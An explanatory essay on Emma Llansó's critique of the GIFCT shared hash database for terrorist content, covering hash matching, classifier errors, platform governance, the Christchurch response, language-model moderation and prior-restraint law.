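# Emma Llansó on automated moderation of terrorist and violent extremist content

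## Emma Llansó and the shared database of terrorist content

Emma Llansó is a lawyer who has worked on free expression online since at least 2009. She directed the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington. From 2016 she criticised a shared database that large internet companies had set up to help one another find and remove terrorist material. The database stores digital fingerprints, called hashes. When one company takes down a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and other companies can then look for copies on their own services. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the database. The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to the GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*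 (2026).

Llansó earned her law degree at Yale and joined CDT in 2009, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Emma Llansó*. She was director of the Free Expression Project by September 2022, when she briefed fellows of the National Press Foundation. She served on the board of the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and human rights groups agree on principles for handling government demands. She also belonged to the advisory networks of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, and the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist content that governments and companies made in May 2019. She contributed to the Santa Clara Principles, which ask platforms to publish figures on what they remove, tell users why, and hear appeals. She represented CDT on safety councils at Twitch and Twitter, which helped found the database she has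 criticized. Georgetown Law, where she has taught as an adjunct professor, describes the abilities and limits of machine learning in content moderation as a particular focus of her work.

### How a match happens

Suppose moderators at one company remove a recruitment video. The company runs the file through a hash function, which computes a short value, called a hash, from the file's contents. If the video fits the GIFCT's published criteria, the company adds the hash to the shared database, usually with a label for the type of content. It does not add the video or any user data.

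A second company computes a hash for each file its users upload and compares it with the list. Under the procedure the GIFCT sets out, a human reviewer at that company examines any matching upload, confirms that it is the same material and then applies the company's own rules. The company may remove the post, restrict it or leave it alone.

Adding an entry to the database therefore doesn't remove any content by itself. At the outset, the founding companies promised in a joint statement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, that "matching content will not be automatically removed". But each member decides how to use the hashes, and may act on a match without review. Two years later, GIFCT's *To Stop Terror Content Online, Tech Needs to Work Together* (2018) described the database as a tool any member could use to "automatically find and remove identical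 terrorist content".

Turning a hash back into a picture is extremely difficult, as GIFCT (2025) notes, and the organisation stores none of the original files. A reviewer who gets a match can look at the upload on their own platform. But anyone who wants to know what the 2.4 million hashes represent has to ask the companies that submitted them, and those companies delete the originals when their retention periods end.

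### Exact copies, near-copies and new material

The files a hash can be used to recognise depend on the information it is computed from. *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* (Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2020), a paper for a transatlantic working group on online speech, distinguishes two kinds of hash. A simple hash depends on exact properties of the file, such as the dimensions of an image and the colour values of its pixels, and changing any of them can produce a completely different hash. If a user trims one row of pixels from a banned picture, its hash may therefore no longer match the original.

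A perceptual hash changes little when someone alters the image slightly, because the function works on relationships among pixels, and the comparison allows for small differences. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the usual example, converts the image to black and white and resizes it to a standard size, so colour filters and changes in size make no difference. It then divides the image into a grid and computes the hash from each square's intensity gradient, meaning how brightness changes across the square.

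Gradients are a good choice because they stay the same when someone brightens a whole picture evenly, whereas a simple hash would change completely. Suppose the left side of a square has a brightness of 40 and the right side has 90, a difference of 50. If someone brightens the picture by 20, the two sides measure 60 and 110, and the difference is still 50.

Because of this tolerance, somebody has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A loose setting catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images, while a strict one lets through edited versions, which people who spread this material do make. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, the GIFCT's executive director, told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2026 that people were already using generative AI tools to alter terrorist content so that it evades moderation.

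Neither kind of hash can find a video that nobody has hashed yet, so companies use classifiers for new material. Developers train these models on examples, which people have often labelled by hand (as hate speech or not, for instance), to predict whether new material belongs to the category. A classifier can flag a video within moments of its first appearance, but it can also wrongly flag harmless material that resembles its training examples. Llansó and colleagues recount that when the blogging platform Tumblr banned nudity and sexual content, its filter produced a wide variety of false alarms.

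A classifier assesses content, while matching software only recognises files that a company has already judged. If that company was wrong, a technically perfect match repeats the error. Political debate tends to call both tools AI. Llansó and colleagues objected to this in 2020, writing that moderation systems contained very little true artificial intelligence and asking policymakers to look at the simpler tools too. The GIFCT's four founding companies distinguished between the two in their founding announcement, which Microsoft (2017) published. They presented the shared database as a joint tool, but on machine-learning classifiers they agreed only to exchange best practices.

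### From a joint announcement to an independent body

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database on 5 December 2016, and Kokalitcheva (2016) reported the plan the same day in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*. The companies said they would share hashes only of the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos they had removed. CDT's *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent* criticised the plan on 6 December and noted that governments had been pressing the companies for years to do more against recruitment by terrorist groups.

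The database began working in spring 2017, a few months before the organisation that would run it existed. The four companies founded that organisation, the GIFCT, on 26 June as a forum for work already under way among themselves and with the European Union and the British government. By December the database held more than 40,000 hashes, and seven more services had joined, including Instagram, LinkedIn and Snap. The companies reported this in an update carried by Microsoft, where they also said that in some cases they were using the hashes to block content before it was posted.

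In its first years, the GIFCT was a coalition chaired by a company executive. In September 2019, after the March attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, it announced that it would become an independent body with its own staff, as Wright (2019) reported in *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content*. That same week, Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's 'Transparency Report' Raises More Questions* reasonably questioned how independent it would be. Industry would still lead the board and, it appeared, still fund the organization, while governments would gain seats on a new advisory committee. The arrangements that followed confirmed much of this. GIFCT (2020) describes an operating board, made up of the four founders and at least one other company, that selected the executive director and provided the operating budget. The chair of the Independent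 Advisory Committee could attend but not vote.

A consortium of companies managed the database until 2022, when, according to GIFCT (2022), the GIFCT's own staff finished taking over its management. The members have since elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, where they join Meta (Facebook's parent company), Microsoft and YouTube. X, formerly Twitter, was the fourth founder but ended its membership in 2025. The GIFCT says X left to concentrate on its internal trust and safety work.

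### How large the database is

GIFCT's figures for the database are not a simple record of growth, because GIFCT has not always distinguished pieces of content from hashes. Its first *Transparency Report*, in July 2019, gave over 200,000 "unique pieces of terrorist content" and named 13 companies with access. A news update that month from GIFCT (2019) called the same 200,000 "unique hashes". One video can have many hashes, because people cut, compress and re-post it. In December 2022 GIFCT published both counts, about 370,000 distinct items and 2.1 million hashes, or nearly six hashes per item.

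The attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 shows how much the number of hashes can differ from the number of videos. In its first response, the GIFCT shared hashes for 36 visually distinct videos, according to its statement that month (GIFCT, 2019). At the end of 2025, 32,258 hashes in the database carried the Halle label. Companies may have added more videos and stills since the first response, but 32,258 is not a count of videos.

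At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, which the GIFCT traced to roughly 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. A year later it held about 2.4 million hashes, but still roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Members had added some 123,500 hashes during 2025, many of which may have been further versions of known items. Removals may also have offset additions, since members withdraw hashes after review or when they no longer hold the original file.

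The database has either doubled or grown twelvefold since 2019, depending on whether the old figure of 200,000 counted items, which have since reached 408,000, or hashes, which have reached 2.4 million. The wording of the 2019 report favours the doubling, but the conflicting label in that month's update leaves some doubt. Comparisons from 2022 onwards are safer, and they show modest growth of about 10 per cent in items and 14 per cent in hashes over three years. The number of distinct videos fell from about 90,000 to 79,000.

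The GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from 33 a year earlier, after seven platforms joined and X left. It lists only 23 of them as using the database or connecting to it, and that list counts Meta, Facebook and Instagram separately, as it does Google and YouTube. TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic, which both joined in 2025, are not on the list. The 13 companies of 2019 are therefore better compared with the 23 than with the 39.

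### Llansó's objections

The companies had a model in the system used to block child abuse imagery. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, keeps hashes of such images, and companies use PhotoDNA to block copies. CDT thought that the terrorism database followed this model, but that the two kinds of content were not comparable. Distributing child abuse imagery is unlawful in any context, but a film of an execution may be propaganda in one post and part of a news report in another. Governments have also never agreed on a definition of terrorist propaganda.

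Llansó bases her main objections on that difference. She argues that a shared list pushes platforms towards one standard, even when their own rules differ. A small company with few moderators will find it easier to block everything on the list than to explain why it hosts something that Facebook or YouTube has rejected.

She also argues that the database spreads errors, because one company's wrong decision can lead many services to remove the same material. Where a service checks uploads before they appear, the mistake stops speech before publication. Llansó and colleagues call this prior restraint, the legal term for stopping speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. They warn against extending this practice, which people accept for spam and malware, to other kinds of speech.

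She also objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. If several platforms remove a user's video within a week, the user may never learn that a shared hash was the reason, and researchers cannot inspect the material behind the hashes to see whether it belongs in the database. In December 2016, before the public knew of any entries in the database, CDT asked the companies to let independent third parties examine its contents regularly.

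## Whether a shared database imposes one standard on all platforms

Every GIFCT member keeps its own rules on terrorist content, and none has to remove a file because it matches a hash, so Llansó is predicting how companies will behave when she says the database will work as a common ban. CDT made this argument on 6 December 2016, the day after the companies announced their plan. It acknowledged that they had promised to review matches themselves, and called this an important distinction because automatic removal would spread every mistake to all participating platforms at once. But it still expected incentives on companies and pressure from governments to produce a common ban.

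### The argument of 2016

CDT argued partly from the lack of an agreed definition of terrorist propaganda. Each company had written its own rules, which variously covered recruitment material, "dangerous organizations" and direct or indirect threats of violence. CDT thought it highly likely that much of the material in the database would be lawful in the United States. The companies might gradually adopt the most restrictive of their definitions. Without a clear rule for what could enter the database, they would also face pressure to add other disturbing material.

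Few dispute this premise. In a report on what the database should contain, GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that terrorism has no universal definition and that people agree even less about violent extremism.

When a company lists a file, CDT said, the other members learn that a peer placed it among the worst it had seen. This might create a legal expectation that they are on notice of allegedly illegal content on their own services. Even if it didn't, a company that kept the file would have to spend time justifying its decision. CDT gave the example of an image that one company could rightly remove when someone tweets it alone and another could rightly keep as the illustration to a news article.

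Small companies would find this hardest, both for financial and reputational reasons and because they lack staff. CDT thought they would probably block whatever was on the list.

Governments would want a say in the list. CDT could imagine the EU using copyright or broadcasting law to require something similar. It also asked about less visible influence through Internet Referral Units, which some governments run to find terrorist material and report it to platforms. If a company removed a video after such a report and then shared the hash, the government's influence would extend to every other member.

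CDT concluded that there was only a "razor thin" chance that the database would become anything other than a list of material banned on every participating service. That conclusion depends mainly on how small companies respond to a match. Government pressure matters more for what goes on the list, which could grow even if every member reviewed every match carefully.

### The comparison with child abuse imagery

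Child abuse images are unlawful in every context, so a reviewer does not need to know why someone posted one, but a reviewer who finds an execution video has to look at the rest of the post. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek found the same contrast inside the industry. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), she quotes Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, as saying that academics, journalists and activists against extremism may have legitimate reasons to share terrorist propaganda.

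CDT's distinction between child abuse images and terrorist material is less clear in some cases. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps the British list of child abuse images, added the cover of the Scorpions' album *Virgin Killer*. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all. Some terrorist material also comes close to the child abuse case. New Zealand's authorities declared all copies of the Christchurch attacker's video and manifesto illegal, and Douek suggests that footage of such extreme violence might justify a shared list, provided that outsiders oversee it. The distinction is strongest for speeches, magazines and recruitment films, which researchers and reporters have ordinary reasons to reproduce.

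### From one list to the structure of the internet

After the Christchurch attack in March 2019, GIFCT members announced that they had added more than 800 new hashes to the database. Douek points out that outsiders could not tell what this number meant, because some of the hashes might have come from news reports that used short clips, and nobody could say what proportion of the circulating versions they covered. Companies were also sharing links. In September 2019, Nick Pickles of Twitter told a Senate committee that if Twitter found a link to something like a manifesto, it could share the link with the rest of the industry.

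In *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*, an April 2019 essay for WIRED, Llansó wrote that companies use bodies like the GIFCT partly to stave off more sweeping government regulation. But her main objection was to centralisation. She argued that the internet serves free expression because it is decentralised and can support many different platforms. Someone whose video breaks Facebook's rules can post it on another site, but only if that site has different rules.

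In 2016 CDT had urged the companies to reconsider the whole project. Llansó said more in favour of cooperation in August 2020 than she had the year before, in an article for Techdirt titled *Content Moderation Knowledge Sharing Shouldn't Be A Backdoor To Cross-Platform Censorship*. It opens by comparing the 10,000 moderators at YouTube and 15,000 at Facebook with the ten, five or even one at sites such as Pinterest, Medium and JustPaste.it. Teams that small cannot cover every language or subject, and she accepted that they could learn from larger companies' methods, and especially from their failures. She thought sharing information was probably essential against abuse that spans several sites.

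But she wanted large services to learn from small ones too. She mentioned methods that small services had developed, such as Wikipedia's community moderation and the juries of users who helped moderate comments on Periscope, a live video service. She also warned that sharing technology with a definition of acceptable speech already "baked in" could make online speech more uniform.

Sharing a hash function is different from sharing a list of hashes. PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint from any picture, and a company can use it with its own list. The GIFCT's database reflects other companies' decisions about what to remove, so a small site that uses it without reviewing matches adopts those decisions along with the technology.

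### What members decide for themselves

The GIFCT replies that members decide for themselves. According to its 2021 report, companies use the hashes in different ways because they have different policies and purposes. A member that reviews a match can tell the others whether it agrees that the hash relates to terrorist activity, and can rate how severe the material is. The hashes also have labels, such as recruitment or graphic violence, so a member could in principle act on one category and ignore another.

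Whatever standard the database creates does not reach all platforms. Some GIFCT members cannot use the image hashes because their services use end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company has nothing to compare with the hashes. Other members do not appear on the GIFCT's list of database users.

The freedom to decide is less useful to small companies that do use the database. The GIFCT interviewed every member in February 2021, when it had 17 or fewer. It reported that review teams varied dramatically in size, knowledge and skills, and that most companies had small teams with very few linguists who knew the rarer dialects. Many platforms also know little about their users, which makes it hard to tell a professor's slide showing a terrorist group's logo from the group's own propaganda. Douek, writing a year earlier, expected that most smaller companies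 would lack the time and resources to check individual matches, and that for many of them the database would be "a take-it-or-leave-it situation".

Douek also gives the best example of why a small platform might still want the list. Mariusz Żurawek, a 26-year-old in Poland, ran the text- and image-sharing site JustPaste.it by himself when supporters of Islamic State began using it for propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic content, but that would have silenced every Arabic speaker on the site. Joining the GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to find and remove the propaganda.

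That is a gain for free expression, and it complicates Llansó's argument. But the same case also supports her. Douek reports that joining took a great deal of time, even though JustPaste.it relied on the classifications already in the database. For a site with one employee, being able to rely on other companies' classifications was a large part of the reason to join.

All this evidence concerns what small companies are able to do, so it makes blocking without review likely but does not establish how often it happens. Douek wrote in 2020 that outsiders did not know how individual platforms used the database. The most useful comparison would be between the proportions of matches that small and large members leave online. If both were close to zero, the database might simply be accurate. If large members left a sizeable share online and small members left almost none, Llansó's prediction would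 look right, though differences in what people post on each service could explain some of the gap.

### Content cartels

Douek shares much of Llansó's worry and cites her on the database's lack of accountability. Douek uses the term "content cartel" for an arrangement in which platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate oversight. Such arrangements let the largest companies set standards for smaller ones. They also create a false impression of agreement. If ten platforms reject a video, a user may assume that all ten considered it, when nine may have followed the first.

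But Douek is less confident that a variety of platforms solves the problem. When Telegram removed a number of Islamic State accounts, their users moved to Riot, and when Riot also acted, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. The decentralisation that Llansó values lets a journalist post footage elsewhere after Facebook rejects it, but it also gives recruiters somewhere to go. Llansó and Douek disagree mainly about how much weight to give each effect.

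Douek thinks whether platforms should cooperate depends on the type of content. Cooperation makes most sense when material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when small companies could not build the tools to find it themselves. Where material is legal and people disagree about it, each platform should make and defend its own rules. For cases in between, Douek wants evidence on matters such as how common the material is, how accurate the technology is and how much harm might result.

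Douek describes "glorification of terrorism" as a notoriously vague category and gives it as one example of a matter that companies should not settle behind a shared consensus. A year later the GIFCT published a breakdown of the database, and 77.2 per cent of the hashed content had the label "Glorification of Terrorist Acts". The label covered content that praises, condones or celebrates attacks, but only from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which made it narrower than the phrase suggests. Graphic violence against defenceless people made up 14.3 per cent of the hashed content, and imminent, credible threats made up 0.1 per cent.

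### How far the list has widened

CDT predicted in 2016 that the list would expand. Some people in the industry had already feared this. Douek quotes a technology executive who said in June of that year that once governments heard of a central database of terrorist images, "they would all come knocking".

At first, the companies could share hashes only of images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list, such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. The Christchurch attacker belonged to none of these organisations, so the companies made an exception for his material. They then wrote a procedure for later attacks. It applies when an attacker has recorded or livestreamed a murder or attempted murder, and the footage is spreading on members' services or seems certain to. By July 2021 the GIFCT had used the procedure twice, after attacks in Halle,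 Germany, and Glendale, Arizona. About 93 per cent of the hashes in the database still related to groups on the UN list.

That month the GIFCT announced that it would add three kinds of material to its database. The first was attackers' manifestos, which had not qualified because their authors were rarely members of listed groups and because the database did not accept PDF documents. The gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. The other two were publications that carry a terrorist group's branding and hashes of web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, a partnership launched by a UN counter-terrorism body.

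The scope did widen, partly in response to a concern that CDT had not mentioned. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed the GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021. Many of the people it consulted thought the narrow scope reflected a bias in counter-terrorism, which concentrates on Islamist groups and neglects white supremacists. The GIFCT saw widening the list as a way to correct that bias.

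Government decisions also gained another way to influence the database, as Tech Against Terrorism flags material from far-right groups that the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have designated as terrorist. Companies resisted going much further, telling the GIFCT in interviews that they worried about pressure from undemocratic governments. The report noted that some countries had put activists, journalists and opposition parties on terrorist lists.

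The 2021 plan also stayed within terrorism and violent extremism. It did not add hate speech or copyright, two areas where CDT had warned of demands for joint action. Texts were still a tiny fraction of the items in the database at the end of 2025, although the count of texts may miss images taken from PDFs, which the plan also covered.

### From voluntary list to legal duty

Llansó warned in 2020 that lawmakers might turn a voluntary industry practice into a legal requirement. This nearly happened in the EU. She wrote that early drafts of the regulation on terrorist content would have required companies to take "proactive measures" to find and remove terrorist propaganda, and that the drafts gave the GIFCT's database as an example. The regulation the EU adopted in 2021 lets providers choose which measures to take.

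Britain has gone further. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) contrasts the Online Safety Act of 2023 with the EU's Digital Services Act, which bars governments from imposing general monitoring duties on platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, writes the Online Safety Act's codes of practice. Its first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended hash matching only for child abuse material. In 2025 it proposed perceptual hash matching for terrorist images and videos, and for intimate images shared without consent. It adopted the intimate-image measure in May 2026.

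Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends hash matching for terrorism content, but the measure is not yet in force. Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister's announcement to Parliament, that either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later, in January 2027 at the earliest.

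The measures in a code are not strictly compulsory. According to a UK government memorandum on a related set of measures, providers may choose alternatives if they can show that these are equally effective. But a provider that follows all the relevant measures is treated as complying with the law. This resembles the situation CDT described in 2016, in which a company may depart from the common practice but has to justify doing so. Following the code will usually be easier for a service with few staff.

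Neither Ofcom's announcement nor the minister's names the GIFCT's database, so the new code doesn't prove that British law has adopted that list. A service that matches hashes needs a list of them and could use the GIFCT's. That database records what companies removed under their own rules, while the British code concerns illegal content. A small service that treated every match as illegal would unknowingly be enforcing other companies' rules rather than the law.

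The number of small services the code will affect depends on its scope. Baker (2026), writing on the social media server of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, warned that it applies to all file-sharing platforms. He expected many small ones to have to comply, block British users, or ignore the fines and wait for Ofcom to seek a court order blocking them. The 2025 proposal was apparently narrower, covering large services at medium or high risk and file-storage and file-sharing services of any size at high risk (Open Rights Group, 2025). If Ofcom kept that limit, the recommendation would not cover a small file-sharing site at low risk, but it might cover a site in JustPaste.it's former position.

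## Errors and blocking before publication

Llansó objects to automated removal because the tools make mistakes, though better tools could reduce them. She also objects to platforms screening speech before anyone can see it, however accurate the screening becomes. She stated this second objection in the title of a 2020 journal commentary, *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*.

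### Mistakes by classifiers

Whether a post breaks the law or a platform's rules often depends on who is speaking, to whom, and in what political or cultural setting. In their 2020 paper, Llansó and colleagues identified the lack of this context as a main weakness of classifiers. Developers can supply some of it, such as the speaker's identity, but only by collecting more data about users.

Training examples cause other errors. A model trained on few posts in a language, or from a particular community, will do worse on that group's speech. The people who label the examples may disagree about what counts as hate speech. Some tools detect nudity partly by measuring how much of a picture is skin-coloured, and they can mistake a desert for a naked body. The team behind Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", advised against using it for automated moderation because it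 made too many errors.

A classifier can also be very accurate overall and still be wrong about most of what it flags, if the material it looks for is rare. In an invented example, users upload 10 million files, of which 1,000 are terrorist content. A classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 950 files correctly, misses 50 and wrongly flags 9,999. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged files are terrorist content, although the classifier is right about 99.9 per cent of all uploads.

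If moderators check each flag, they have to look at almost 11,000 files to find the 950 flagged correctly. If the software deletes whatever it flags, it removes 9,999 harmless files. A classifier with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 1,000 files wrongly, slightly more than it would flag correctly.

Platforms publish few figures that allow this calculation for terrorist content, but Facebook's figures on nudity give some idea of the scale. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, reports that Facebook acted on 66.6 million items under its nudity rules in the last quarter of 2024 and later restored 1.39 million, or about 2 per cent. Users appealed 3.1 million of these decisions, and Facebook reversed about 42 per cent of those. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the other 63 million could be much lower,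 but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is.

Llansó and colleagues saw a conflict here between engineering and human rights law. Engineers judge a system by its overall performance, while human rights law usually concerns whether a particular decision was justified. Millions of correct decisions about other people's posts don't help a journalist whose report is wrongly removed.

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) puts more weight on how moderation works overall and argues for judging it by proportionality and probability. For example, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, and within a month its automated systems were also hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff. Under her approach, a platform should weigh the harm from each kind of mistake and decide which it would rather make. This helps a platform set a filter's sensitivity,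 but the people it wrongly blocks still need someone to review their cases.

### When a correct match is still a mistake

Hash matching can cause errors even when it correctly identifies a copy. The match may repeat another company's misjudgement or block a news report that contains a listed video. An engineer who tested only whether the software found true copies would count both as successes.

A human reviewer can catch the mistake about the news report by reading the rest of the post. The bad listing is harder to catch because the reviewer has to question another company's decision, often without knowing the reason for it.

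In a February 2019 letter to the European Parliament, which Access Now (2019) published, CDT and dozens of other signatories warned that filters cannot take context into account. They also complained that the public knew almost nothing about the shared database's error rates. Errors have persisted, and Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) lists hash matching among the tools that routinely take down lawful speech, including documentation of abuses. It summarises an October 2025 discussion among members of the initiative, on whose board Llansó served.

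### Missing footage from Syria

The best-known evidence of this harm comes from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses in the Syrian war. The 2019 letter cited the group's report that YouTube had deleted over 100,000 of "its videos". Weeks later, Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* repeated the figure and attributed the deletions to YouTube's automated tools.

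The phrase "its videos" is probably imprecise, because the Archive collects material that other people have posted. In August 2017 WITNESS (2017), a group that promotes the use of video in human rights work, wrote that the Archive itself had not had any material removed. Another Syrian organisation, the Violation Documentation Center, had lost its whole channel.

Taipei Times (2020) reports that the Archive saves copies of posts on its own servers and runs a script each month to check whether the originals are still online. By May 2020 more than 350,000 YouTube videos had disappeared, up from 200,000 a year earlier. The Economist, in a passage that Guerrini reposted, reported that 21 per cent of the nearly 1.75 million videos the Archive had catalogued by June 2020 were no longer available.

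A video's page may be missing because the person who posted it deleted it or closed the account, or because a moderator removed it after a complaint. Where software was responsible, the count doesn't separate removals by a classifier from removals by hash matching, or matches with YouTube's own hashes from matches with those in the shared database. The count is good evidence that footage of the war was disappearing on a large scale, but it can't be used to determine how much of the loss, if any, was due to the GIFCT's database.

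Restored videos are better evidence of error, since YouTube had to reconsider its decision before restoring them. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in March 2021 that the Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017. Sight Magazine carried a story about one case, in which the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked YouTube about the account of a man named Razzouk. YouTube said it had deleted his videos by mistake and restored 17 of them, although nobody had appealed through its own process.

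Such footage can matter in court. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant over killings in Libya, based mostly on videos and social media posts. When Human Rights Watch rechecked the online evidence cited in its own reports, it found that 11 per cent was gone. Its *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) accepts that platforms will remove material that incites violence, but asks them to archive it so that investigators can use it. This would preserve the evidence, though the public would still not see it.

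The Archive's monthly check works only for posts that were published. If a platform blocks a video during upload, archivists have no page to check and nothing to copy, and the person who filmed it may have the only copy.

### Christchurch and the case for speed

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The attack is the best argument for blocking videos at upload. Rosen (2019) gave Facebook's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and the video had about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. No user reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's classifiers missed it because they had few similar examples to train on.

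By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video, blocking 1.2 million of them, or about 14 a second, before anyone could see them. If Facebook's 15,000 or so reviewers had checked every copy, each would have had about 100 to review that day on top of their other work, while the copies stayed online or waited in a queue.

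YouTube hashed the original video immediately, but people kept uploading altered versions, at times one every second. They added watermarks, changed the size or turned the people in the footage into animations. Normally, YouTube's software passed suspicious videos to moderators, who decided what to do with them. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting* recounts how Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, suspended this human review and let the software delete videos by itself. YouTube also switched off searches for recent uploads.

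Mohan called the decision a "trade-off", because the software also deleted many videos that broke no rules. In KETR's radio interview *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), he said the company had known that these would include legitimate news reports. News organisations could appeal and get their videos back.

The invented figures above help explain why this was easier to defend than it would be on an ordinary day. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million uploads are copies of the banned video, instead of 1,000. The same classifier now catches 95,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,900 other files, so about 91 per cent of its flags are right. It removes almost as many harmless posts as before, but a hundred times as many copies of the video. Once people stop uploading so many copies, the share of correct flags falls again. Just Security reached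 a similar view for different reasons, accepting that suspending human review may have been right for Christchurch but opposing it for removals in general.

Facebook blocked 1.2 million uploads of the video, but we cannot tell from that number how much reporting or protest it stopped. The company had banned the video even when people shared it to raise awareness or a news report used only a segment. Rosen acknowledged that some people had posted it to denounce the violence. Blocking their posts was correct under Facebook's rule. Many people would accept that rule for a murderer's own film of his victims, but it depends on a judgement about the value of the footage, which an error rate would not reveal.

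### What language models have changed

The technical part of the 2020 paper is now out of date. Its example of advanced text generation was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for the view that existing machine-learning methods might have reached their limits. Platforms now use large language models, which can interpret a post using the surrounding text and follow a written policy.

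*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes this better grasp of context as perhaps the main advantage of language models. It cites research in which the models decoded up to 98.5 per cent of disguised words, such as "unalive" for suicide, when they had the surrounding text. Companies can also revise a model's instructions quickly when their rules change. According to the Global Network Initiative, some companies now use language models to help handle appeals and write notices to users.

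A language model could reduce one of the errors in hash matching by reading the caption and comments after a match and recognising that the clip belongs to a news report. It would have much less context to judge from if a witness posted raw footage without explanation.

Other weaknesses on the 2020 list have lasted longer. The Global Network Initiative found that moderation tools had improved greatly by late 2025 but still could not fully interpret nuance and intent, and were less accurate in languages with little training data. In one case, a translation error had turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands. Wisniak expected language models to perform worst in wars and other crises, when people use new slurs and refer to events missing from the training data. Facebook and YouTube had given a similar reason for missing the Christchurch video. Models have advanced since she wrote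 in April 2025, but they still have difficulty with new events.

PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reported that Mohan, by then YouTube's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the platform's AI moderation was improving "literally every week", while creators were complaining of wrongly terminated channels. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote in 2026 that automated moderation had become permanent but that "the jury is still out" on whether it would become precise enough to reduce wrongful removals.

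Language models may also spread errors in much the way Llansó fears the database does. Only a few companies supply the underlying models, and a small platform may adopt one without much retraining. Wisniak gives the example of a developer whose model wrongly classifies pro-Palestinian users as terrorists. Platforms that build on the model could all silence the same people, even if their own rules allow the posts and they have never shared a hash.

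### Does voluntary filtering count as prior restraint?

Courts have long been more suspicious of stopping speech in advance, known as prior restraint, than of punishing it later. Vargas Penagos traces prior restraint to the licensing of books after the invention of printing, and sets out legal scholars' objections to it. The speaker needs permission from an official or a court to publish. Publication is delayed, and news can lose its value within days. Someone also has to judge the speech before it has had any effect, which involves guesswork.

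With an upload filter, by contrast, users do not apply for permission, and a post that passes appears almost at once. Only people whose posts the filter blocks have to appeal and wait. If it blocked only unlawful material, nobody with a lawful post would have to do so. Accuracy therefore matters more to this objection than the title of Llansó's commentary suggests.

But part of the objection would apply even to a much better filter. The platform would still have to scan everyone's uploads to find the few it wants to block. It would also decide before the public has seen the material, so nobody else could argue that it decided wrongly. This is a serious problem where people disagree about what the category covers. Measuring the software more carefully can't settle whether a clip glorifies an attack or reports on it.

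The legal doctrine of prior restraint, however, was developed to limit governments. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from refusing to publish. Mei (2026) explains that American law has come to treat content moderation as editorial judgement, so laws that compel or forbid it are presumptively unconstitutional. Facebook's decision to use a hash filter is therefore closer in law to a newspaper's decision not to print a letter than to a government ban. Mei criticises this development for separating free speech law from its democratic purposes. But under current law, calling a voluntary filter a prior restraint is an argument about its effect on speakers and does not imply that they could win in an American court.

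The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must protect free expression from private interference as well as their own. Vargas Penagos therefore argues that voluntary upload filters are prior restraints too, and that states have to provide safeguards against their misuse. The court has not yet settled what duties social media companies themselves have to their users. It is less hostile to prior restraint than American courts are, and since 1991 has allowed such measures subject to "the most careful scrutiny".

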